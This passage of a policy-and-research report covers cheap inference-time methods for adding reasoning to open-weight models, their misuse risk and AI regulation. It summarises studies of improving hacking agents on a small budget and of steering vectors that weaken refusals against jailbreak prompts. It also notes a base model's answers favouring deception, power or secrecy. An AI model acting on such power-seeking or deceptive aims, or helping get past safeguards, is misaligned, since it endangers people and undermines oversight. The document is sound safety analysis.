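The earlier experiments suggest that these methods are most promising for models with no reasoning version, and companies and research projects still release large base models. Raschka's gallery lists one with 535 billion parameters from the open research project Marin and one with 280 billion parameters in Baidu's ERNIE family, both from November 2026. Until someone trains such a model to reason, a user could get part of the benefit of that training from a better prompt, a lower temperature or a well-chosen opening word, at almost no cost. Fine-tuning a model of that size takes far more memory than running it, so the small training runs above are a poor guide to the cost.

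A similar argument applies to models adapted to a language or subject with little commercial value. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* notes that Amazon's announcement mentions no Indian language, and advises teams working in Indian languages to test Ergo first. If a community has adapted a text model to its own language, logit arithmetic might add reasoning to that model.

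This remains a guess, because the experiments covered mainly mathematics, science and programming, mostly in English. A guider that knows little of the language could make the answers worse. A strong multilingual reasoning model might also do better than a small adapted one, even with gaps in its vocabulary. A fairly cheap test would be to compare the adapted model, with and without guidance, against two or three unmodified reasoning models on questions written by native speakers.

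Lack of training skill is not always a good reason to choose inference-time methods over fine-tuning. Changing the temperature takes no expertise, and neither does using a vector file that someone else has prepared for the same model. But running ThinkLogit or Power-SMC requires custom software, which may be harder than fine-tuning through a commercial service. Amazon already offers such a service for Ergo through SageMaker.

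Occasional use is a better reason to choose inference-time methods over training. A researcher with 20 hard questions doesn't need a training run that becomes worthwhile only after a thousand, and would do better to sample many times from the best reasoning model available. Repeated sampling adds to the reasoning ability the developer trained into that model, whereas steering a base model towards its own reasoning version only tries to recreate that ability.

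### How much depends on the large developers

Open releases bring much larger gains than vectors, samplers or small adapters, and cover far more subjects than any experiment with those methods. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more training after the initial text-prediction stage, including RL in hundreds of fields. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the extra training raised the score from 55.95% to 61.2%. Every user received the improvement, and it did not multiply the cost of an answer.

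The models have also become more useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that companies now pay Anthropic for. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but the broader point is plausible, given that Revolut trusts GLM-5.3 with the work of 2,000 engineers.

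Inference-time methods also depend on developers releasing model weights. The base models in the experiments, and many of the models used as guides, came from companies such as Alibaba and Meta. If large developers stopped releasing weights, users could keep improving the models they already had, but steering and sampling would not add the knowledge that the next generation of models would contain.

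That dependence could become a problem, because companies can change how they release their models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after launch, under a stricter licence than before, and then launched GLM-5.4 with no date for the weights. If developers began to publish base models but sell the reasoning versions, the methods in the earlier sections would matter much more. Small teams could still use the open reasoning models of 2026 as teachers and guides, so they could probably restore some of the missing reasoning ability with a cheap training run.

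## Misuse and the loss of safety training

If a small team can cheaply add reasoning to a model, so can someone planning a fraud or a break-in. The danger depends partly on how much a small budget can improve a harmful skill. It also depends on whether the model still refuses harmful requests, since a change that improves its reasoning could make it more willing to help with a crime. Few, if any, studies have tested the reasoning methods themselves for misuse, so most of the evidence comes from related research.

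### What $36 adds to a hacking agent

The clearest figures come from computer security. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which cost less than $36 to rent. An agent is a program that lets a model run commands, read the results and choose its next step. The agent in this study used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024 with no reasoning training.

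The tasks came from capture-the-flag contests, where players solve security puzzles and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text. For the main comparison, the researchers used 36 tasks from a contest for secondary-school students and kept another 54 for practice. They assumed an attacker with no stronger model and no expert to ask, so every improvement had to come from the model's own attempts and from knowing which had worked.

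| Kind of improvement | When it uses compute | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts at the same task | During the attack | No |
| More steps within each attempt | During the attack | No |
| New instructions, written by the model after a failure | During the attack | No |
| A new way of working for the agent, designed by the model | Beforehand | No |
| Further training on the model's own successes | Beforehand | Yes |

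With its ordinary settings, the agent solved an average of 58% of the 36 tasks in one attempt. Rewriting the instructions after each failure was the most effective change within the budget. It raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or about eight more tasks.

The baseline makes the improvement in skill look bigger than it was, because the improved agent had several tries at each task and the baseline agent had only one. If every task had the same 58% chance of success, a second try would raise the success rate to 82%, since 1 − 0.42² = 0.82. In practice the agent often got stuck repeating the same command, and extra attempts helped less and less. But an attacker can use all those attempts, because a successful break-in is usually easy to recognise. The 40% improvement is therefore a fair measure of what an attacker gets for the money, even if much of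 it comes from repeated attempts.

Training the model further, with five passes over just 33 of its own successful runs, also improved its results on the test tasks, whatever the number of attempts. Ten passes made its attempts less varied, so it gained less from repeated tries. Training was a poor use of a $36 budget, though, because the attacker also had to collect practice tasks, try different settings and evaluate the results, so the inference-time changes were the greater concern at that budget.

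Repeated attempts do not suit every target. Wei and colleagues distinguish systems that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on their own machine, from live systems whose state carries over between attempts. A login page, for example, may lock an account after a few failures. The 40% figure applies only to school-level tasks. More attempts and longer attempts also raised scores on two harder collections of contest problems, again with diminishing returns.

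### How close open models are to the frontier in hacking

An attacker today would start from a better model, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) indicates how much better. In it, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, compared two open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 separate security tasks and on simulated company networks. The tasks range from beginner's exercises to problems that require ten years' experience. An attack on the main network has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

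| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the separate tasks | Result on the main network | Price of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

AISI puts the overall delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That range slightly understates the delay for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that was not itself at the frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than separate tasks to compare the models on. The networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

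The delay between closed and open models could widen again. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and AISI's results do not show how soon open models will match them. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. The test measured how far each model could get towards exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of this work.

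At these prices, an attacker could spend the $36 from that experiment on about 30 runs of 100 million tokens each from DeepSeek V4-Pro, instead of on improving a 2024 model. For hacking, a newer model is therefore likely to be more useful than an old one improved by a clever method.

An attacker can also combine a newer model with a larger budget. AISI and the security company Irregular conclude in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's security tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed 50 million. No model completed the 20-hour network until AISI allowed it at least 30 million.

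Thirty million tokens would cost about $14 at GLM-5.2's price, so cost is hardly an obstacle. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32, then made no further progress, despite a limit of 100 million tokens. In a separate evaluation, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the same limit. Extra tokens help most when a model is already capable enough to use them.

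It is unclear why GLM-5.2 stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have failed to keep track of a long plan. Better reasoning might help with keeping track of a plan but would do less to make up for missing hacking skill. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Running GLM-5.2 on the same network with and without a reasoning intervention, at equal token budgets, would show whether the methods in this field shorten the delay.

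### Why biology and chemistry are different

Inference-time methods suit mathematics and hacking because a computer can often check an attempt within seconds. Each trial of a laboratory procedure, by contrast, takes materials, equipment and days of work, and requires practical skill that no text supplies. A model also has to know the relevant facts, and none of these methods adds facts to its weights. Large gains on AIME are therefore weak evidence of how much a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

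The usual test of dangerous knowledge is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that human experts scored 43.3% on the chemistry questions and that every frontier model it tested scored significantly higher. Reasoning models had no consistent advantage over their standard counterparts on the paper's chemistry tests.

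In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% on the biology questions and 73.3% on chemistry, while Llama 4 Maverick, which has no reasoning training, scored 86.4% and 76.5%. These scores are what one would expect if the questions mostly test recall, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

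No published study appears to have added reasoning to a model at inference time and then measured its score on WMDP or a similar benchmark. The closest results are on GPQA Diamond, whose graduate-level questions include chemistry and biology. Logit arithmetic raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by about five points, and rank-1 adapters raised another model's by nine. The gains are evidently not confined to mathematics, which is a reason to run the missing test. They are weak evidence of danger, because picking the right answer from four is far easier than carrying out a procedure.

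Inference-time methods can also suppress hazardous knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a change to the activations of Zephyr-7B that cut its score on WMDP's computer-security questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell by less than a point. This could be useful to a company that hosts a model for the public. It offers no protection once people have the weights, because the knowledge is still in them and anyone can run the model without the change.

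### Base models have no refusals to lose

A base model has not been trained to refuse requests, so someone who improves its reasoning, for example with power sampling, has no safety training to get around. The model may still occasionally decline a request, because its training text includes people declining things.

Some reasoning training may make a model somewhat more cautious. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with its R1-distilled version. One language model read pairs of answers and described how the two sets differed. A second language model then tried to use each description to identify which model had written new answers. On questions about personality and values, 108 of 135 descriptions passed this test.

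The base model's answers sometimes endorsed harm or deception, and sometimes took on characters that wanted power or secrecy. The distilled model's answers rejected harm, described the model as an AI without goals of its own and favoured human oversight. Pope and colleagues suggest that distillation passed on some of the safety training of the DeepSeek model that generated the examples. However, their test covers typical statements of opinion, and a model whose stated opinions favour human oversight may still answer a dangerous request.

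Methods that borrow from a reasoning model may transfer some of its caution as well as its habit of checking. Logit arithmetic adds whatever training changed in the small guider, and token replacement could have a similar effect wherever the two models would respond differently. Power sampling uses no second model, so it cannot add caution in this way. Nobody seems to have compared the refusals of models improved by these different methods, although a standard set of harmful requests would be enough to do so.

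A ready-made reasoning model is not necessarily much more cautious than a steered base model. QwQ-32B refused only 33.7% of the hazardous chemistry requests in one test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. A steered base model's lack of refusals therefore gives an attacker less of an advantage than it might seem.

### Steering can weaken refusals by accident

Many people will apply these methods to instruction-tuned models, which do refuse harmful requests and could stop doing so. Anyone with the weights can remove refusals deliberately, and AISI notes that this is often easy. Accidental damage therefore makes little difference to a determined attacker. It matters more to a charity or school that adds a vector to improve its chatbot, opens the chatbot to the public and doesn't realise that the safety training no longer works properly.

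Several studies from 2026 show that this can happen. They measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Some requests are plain, and others include an adversarial prompt (a "jailbreak") meant to get around the model's refusals.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six chat models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusing, such as openness and self-awareness. On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple adversarial prompts, the change ranged from a 57-point rise to a 50-point fall, depending on the trait.

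When a model is about to refuse, its activations shift in a characteristic direction. A vector for an unrelated trait may happen to point partly the opposite way, which seems to be why adding it makes refusals less likely. In five of the six models, a vector's overlap with this refusal direction strongly predicted its effect on safety, with correlations of about −0.92 to −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship. Among the Qwen models with a clear relationship, the same overlap had a larger effect in larger models, which suggests that steering large models is riskier.

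A steering vector meant only to change formatting can also make a model less safe. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one to make three chat models write valid JSON, a common data format. It raised the share of valid outputs from 61–69% to 69–81%, but the models also answered more of the 400 harmful requests in a test set. A second vector, meant to stop the models refusing harmless requests, had a similar side effect. When Xiong and colleagues combined steering with automated adversarial attacks, the attacks' success rates exceeded 80%.

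They trace the problem to the first few words of the answer. A refusal usually starts with a recognisable phrase, and a model that begins differently tends to go on to answer. Reasoning methods often change how an answer begins. For example, one of the RL-trained vectors described earlier worked largely by making Qwen start with "To". Such a vector could plausibly weaken refusals, but that is a guess until someone measures it.

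An operator who checks only plain requests could miss the damage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five steering methods to reduce needless refusals in four instruction-tuned models. To protect proper refusals, they included examples of them when preparing the steering vectors. The table shows safety scores, where 1 means no harmful answers.

| Model | Plain harmful requests: before | Change after steering | With adversarial prompts: before | Change after steering |
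|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

On plain requests, most of the changes in safety were not statistically significant. With adversarial prompts, safety fell for every model and every method. Scores on GSM8K and a general-knowledge test mostly held steady, so a team that tested only for better reasoning would have missed the drop in safety.

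The vectors in these studies target traits, formats and needless refusals. It is still unknown how far the results apply to vectors that improve reasoning. The geometric explanation suggests that the answer depends on the vector, and that some vectors might even make a model safer.

### Repairing a steering vector

The damage does not have to be permanent. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that they could remove the harmful part of a vector and keep most of its intended effect. If v is the steering vector and r is a direction of length one, the corrected vector is

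v_new = v − (r·v) r

which they then stretch back to v's original length. The subtraction removes whatever part of v lies along r.

The difficulty is finding r. An earlier, simpler correction used the known refusal direction, but a model's refusals depend on more than one direction. Li and Kasneci instead used gradient descent to search for a direction whose removal would restore refusals of harmful requests, while limiting the loss of the intended effect and avoiding new refusals of harmless requests. The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, over three steered traits and seven kinds of request.

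| Model | No steering | Steering | Simple correction | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The learned correction left both Qwen models safer than they were before steering and brought Llama almost back to its starting point. Some results were worse than the averages. Llama's worst result rose from 4.7% to 51.2% with steering and fell to 8.3% after the correction. The test included kinds of adversarial prompts that the search had not used, so the correction was not just fitted to known attacks.

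The main obstacle for a small organisation is that it may not know it needs the repair. The search also takes more work than averaging activations and requires a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. It would make more sense for the publisher of a vector to correct it once, so that everyone who downloads it benefits.

### Training and answer selection have side effects too

Small training runs carry the same kind of risk. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained a low-rank adapter to help Qwen2.5-32B notice when someone was steering it. Without any steering, the adapted model complied with 23 of 100 harmful requests, compared with one before the training. The training was unrelated to harmful requests and included ordinary instruction data to limit side effects.

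A very narrow change to the weights can also have broad effects. Pope and colleagues found that after ten edits to individual facts, a Llama 3 base model drifted into unrelated politics and became more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard yes-or-no test detected almost no change because the differences appeared only in longer answers.

Choosing among several answers does not change a model's weights or activations, but it can still affect safety. The study described here is closer to the reasoning methods than the steering studies are. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small instruction-tuned models to reason about safety rules before answering, using examples from seven reasoning models. The trained models still gave some unsafe answers, so the researchers generated eight answers to each request and compared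 rules for picking one. Changes in the table are averages across the models, relative to generating a single answer.

| Rule for picking one of eight answers | Attack success rate, over three benchmarks | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about the same | −2% |
| Most probable per token | +8% to +32% | +5% |
| Most confident | +46% to +87% | +6% |
| Internally least like the original model | −28% to −35% | −8% |

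Here, the version of best-of-N that picks the answer with the highest average probability per token improved arithmetic but made unsafe answers more common. This is the most direct evidence so far that a method for better reasoning can accidentally reduce safety, although it comes from small models with an unusual kind of training. The same version of best-of-N accounted for a good part of power sampling's gain on MATH500. Power sampling also favours probable answers, so anyone who uses it on a public chatbot should test for the same problem.

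The last rule improved safety by avoiding answers that resembled those of the original model. Pathmanathan and Huang describe the loss of usefulness as minimal, but scores fell by about 8% on GSM8K and 11% on a general-knowledge test. An operator would have to decide whether the extra safety justified these losses and eight times as much generation.

### How much risk do cheap methods add?

A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, ban people who abuse it and withdraw it if necessary. AISI points out that the company permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Inference-time methods add to the problem because they can improve a model after its release. Somebody may find such a method a year later, and people can then use it on private machines where no provider will notice.

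A small improvement can also have a large effect on a job with many steps. Suppose an attack needs 32 successful steps in a row. A model that completes each step 95% of the time finishes the attack 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). If its success rate per step rises to 97%, it finishes 38% of the time. This example exaggerates the effect, because real attacks allow retries and detours, but it shows why a gain of a few points on a benchmark might matter. Attackers also have money to spend. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone takes more than a billion dollars a year from its victims.

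The opposing argument compares each method with what people can already download. By that standard, most interventions on base models look unimportant, because they recover only part of the ability of a free reasoning model. An attacker who can run Kimi K3 does not need a steered Qwen2.5. Developers make the same argument about whole models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls its model's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial" compared with existing open-weight models.

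This comparison is sound for a single decision but can mislead over a long series. If each new model or method is one point better than the last, each adds little, but 20 of them add 20 points. The comparison also holds only if an attacker uses the method instead of a better model. Someone who applies it to the best open model available gets a system that is not available to download.

In programming, repeated sampling has already taken gpt-oss-120b to a gold-medal score that no open model in a later comparison reached in one attempt. A similar gain in hacking would make a capability available sooner, though perhaps not by much. AISI describes the four-to-seven-month delay as time for defenders to prepare, so a cheap method that shortened it by two months would give them two months less. Such methods therefore seem more worrying when people use them on the strongest open models, and in fields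 where a computer can check the result, than when they make an old base model reason a little better.

Defenders can use the same methods, and because they own the systems they are protecting, they can attack copies of them and reset those copies as often as they like, whereas an outsider attacking a live system often gets only a few tries. Defenders may also have access to the best closed models before open ones catch up. However, they have to find and fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one, and a small organisation may take months to install an existing fix.

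Safety research also benefits from open weights. The corrected steering vectors, the suppression of dangerous knowledge and the comparison of internal activations all required access to a model's weights, as does some of AISI's own research. If only the developers had the weights, outside researchers could not have found most of the side effects described here or tested the repairs.

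## Release decisions and laws that count training compute

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States decide which developers face the strictest rules largely by how much computation those developers used to train a model. A method that improves a finished model with little or no training adds almost nothing to that total. Much of the responsibility therefore stays with the developer releasing the weights, who has to judge beforehand what other people might get the model to do.

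### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. Under the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) from the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale harm that the most advanced models might cause). The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

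If a model took 3×10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁴. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic-risk status, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose above 10²³.

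The line is relative so that it treats large and small models alike. For many language models, the Commission approximates training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Further training on D′ tokens costs 6 × P × D′, so it passes a third of the original only when D′ is more than D/3. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need about six trillion more, whatever the model's size. The cheap training runs in the previous comparison of costs come nowhere near that:

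| Project | Model it modified | One-third line (operations) | Compute used | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 1.2×10²⁴ | 1.2×10¹⁹ | 0.001% |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 1.2×10²³ | 1.7×10¹⁹ | 0.01% |
| DeepScaleR | Distilled Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 5.5×10²² | 2×10²¹ | 4% |

These rough estimates convert GPU-hours into operations with the Commission's other formula, which multiplies the time by the chips' peak speed and by the share of that speed the program achieves, assumed here to be half. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* reports that an earlier draft set a much stricter threshold of about 3×10²¹ operations. DeepScaleR would have reached two-thirds of that.

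Power sampling needs no training, and a researcher can make a steering vector by averaging activations from a few hundred prompts. Under the compute criterion, making or using such a method does not make anyone a provider, however much it improves the model. But the criterion is only a guide to whether the model has changed significantly, so a vector that made a mediocre model good at hacking could in principle count as a significant change. A sampler would be harder to count this way, because it leaves the model unchanged.

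The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this reading. It limits provider status to "exceptional circumstances" and names only one, a modification that uses more than a third of the original compute. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has also published answers that tie a modifier's duties to how much the model is modified and who controls the resulting system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

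A modifier who crosses the threshold with an ordinary model has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the model has systemic-risk status, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties, which include evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. These rules are now in force. An amendment to the Act in July 2026 delayed many duties for high-risk uses of AI but not those for general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August.

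### Who answers for a small change

It is unclear who is responsible for a modified model when the modification falls below the one-third threshold. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick concludes that responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider. The firm also notes that the guidelines do not settle whether one modifier's small changes add up over time, and advises modifiers to keep a running total.

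A company that licenses a model to a few business customers can write reporting duties into their contracts, but one that publishes weights has no such relationship with the people who download them. The Act doesn't require people who modify the model to report back either. Adding conditions to the licence could also make the company lose the Act's exemption for open-source models, which requires that anyone can use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The Commission accepts narrow restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

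One reason for the Commission's one-third threshold is that the original provider of a systemic-risk model "cannot reasonably foresee" how larger modifications would change the model's risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, a company that releases a powerful open-weight model ought to consider steering, sampling and cheap fine-tuning in its own risk assessment. This would assign the work to companies with the money and expertise to do it, but it is an inference from the guidelines, which do not state such a duty explicitly.

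### Training thresholds in American states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model trained with 9.5×10²⁵ operations on text prediction and 10²⁵ on reasoning therefore exceeds the threshold. Ordinary inference appears not to count, because generating answers neither trains nor modifies a model.

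According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers those who "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, and separately defines large developers as those with annual revenues above $500 million. Its definition of a developer also refers to the compute the person has used or intends to use. A university that adds a small adapter to someone else's very large model should therefore not be covered.

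California had earlier considered a separate rule for modifying existing models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a threshold of 3×10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. This was 30% of the bill's main threshold, similar to the EU's fraction, but it was fixed and would not have fallen for smaller models.

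New York's legislature paid more attention to distillation. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and also models distilled from them at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. Even the original distillation clause would not have covered s1, which took seven GPU-hours to train.

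The difference between the European and Californian thresholds matters for the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses 104 billion parameters for each token. By the formula above, it would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion training tokens and 10²⁶ after about 160 trillion. For comparison, Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. The estimate leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning, which may have used a lot of compute, but the model is probably above the European threshold and quite possibly below the Californian one. According to the National Law Review, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes.

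### Whether inference defeats the thresholds

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a rapid shift of compute from training to inference could derail regulation based on training thresholds. Two copies of a model count the same under a training threshold because they have had the same training, even if one gets a thousand times as much compute per question and solves problems that the other can't.

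Davidson and colleagues had already quantified this concern in 2023 by expressing each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same gain. If a technique is equivalent to a fivefold increase, a model trained with 2×10²⁴ operations can perform like one trained with 10²⁵, even though its training compute is well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

For example, OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. The Commission's formula converts this to about 4×10²⁴ operations, or 7.5×10²⁴ if the chips had run at peak speed throughout. Both figures are below 10²⁵. Yet GenCluster raised the model's score at the informatics olympiad from roughly 244 points, with one attempt per problem, to 447, a gold-medal score.

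Changing the law to count inference compute too would hardly help. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token, so GenCluster's 14.6 billion tokens took around 1.5×10²⁰ operations, or 1/25,000 of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b. Someone could repeat the whole contest about 8,000 times before using a third of the training compute. A law that added up all of a model's inference would mostly apply to popular services answering easy questions.

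Defenders of thresholds treat compute as a rough guide to danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Compute suits that purpose because a developer can estimate it before there is a finished model to test. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and leaves open the use of other measures. The Commission can also give systemic-risk status to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

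That power resolves Ord's objection only if officials learn of the capability in time. If the model is hosted, they may learn in time, and the company can then restrict it. If a new sampling method makes an open-weight model dangerous a year after release, the Commission can impose duties on its developer but cannot retrieve the copies already downloaded.

Even the first filter relies on developers reporting their compute honestly, since providers' own declarations currently determine whether the most demanding duties apply. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to check such claims.

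Ord also pointed out that costly inference would make open weights less important, because someone with a copy of a model would still need the chips to run it well. This applies to anyone running thousands of capable agents at once, and authorities may be able to monitor that many chips. The need for chips is a weaker barrier to someone pursuing a single valuable target, because the olympiad search cost only a few thousand dollars at public token prices.

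The European count does include inference that developers use to prepare training data. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts towards the total used to determine systemic risk, unless the data is public. Developers can leave out the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data or to train a teacher model for distillation. A team that trains on somebody else's published reasoning therefore counts almost none of the compute that went into producing it.

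Rules about how AI is used don't require counting training compute. From 2 December 2026 the EU prohibits AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban covers people who use a system for that purpose as well as those who put one on the market without reasonable safety measures. It applies to users whether they trained the model, steered it or only wrote a prompt. Such a ban can work where police can identify offenders and punishment deters others. But punishing an attack that could kill thousands of people is a poor substitute for preventing it.

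### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can test a model directly for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, released in August 2025, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. They could not learn this by testing the released version, because it refused many harmful requests and anyone with the weights could remove the refusals.

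The researchers therefore did what an attacker might do, using reinforcement learning to make versions of gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They let the biology version search the web while it worked, and trained the cybersecurity version on capture-the-flag puzzles. They then gave these versions the tests that OpenAI uses to assess its most advanced models.

The modified versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI cites these results as part of its reason for releasing the model.

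This was a much harder test than checking whether a model refuses bad requests. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training expertise, so the results probably came close to the worst that fine-tuning could do at the time. However, OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release. The comparison with other open models also leaves out how small steps add up over many releases.

The test was also limited to methods its designers had thought of. Within months, GenCluster greatly improved the same model's programming results without changing its weights. This shows how much a model's best result can improve after release, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's conclusion was wrong, because a programming contest is not an attack.

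### Leaving a margin for later methods

If a model tests just below a danger threshold, a small later improvement can push it over. The company behind a hosted model can manage this by testing again and adding restrictions. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, called for a new full assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. The developer of such a model therefore has to allow for years of later improvements before releasing it.

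California came close to writing such an allowance into law. An early version of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have let developers declare a model safe only after "accounting for a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications". It is difficult to decide how large a margin is reasonable.

Testers should use the methods that already exist before adding any margin. Researchers knew about repeated sampling long before gpt-oss came out, and a large developer can easily afford the full olympiad search. Running each test at several budgets would also help, because if the score is still rising at the largest budget, the tester has not found the model's limit. For hacking, the study of the $36 attacker gives a rough idea of the minimum gain to expect.

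The margin then covers methods that nobody has invented yet, and the best available guide to its size is how much earlier models improved after release. Suppose a developer considers a score of 60% on some test dangerous, and its model reaches 45% with the best current methods. If similar models later gained eight points on average, with a standard deviation of five, the chance that this one will pass 60% is about 8%, assuming the gains are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of ten, the chance is 24%. The average gain is the same in both cases, so a developer that knows only the average can badly underestimate the risk.

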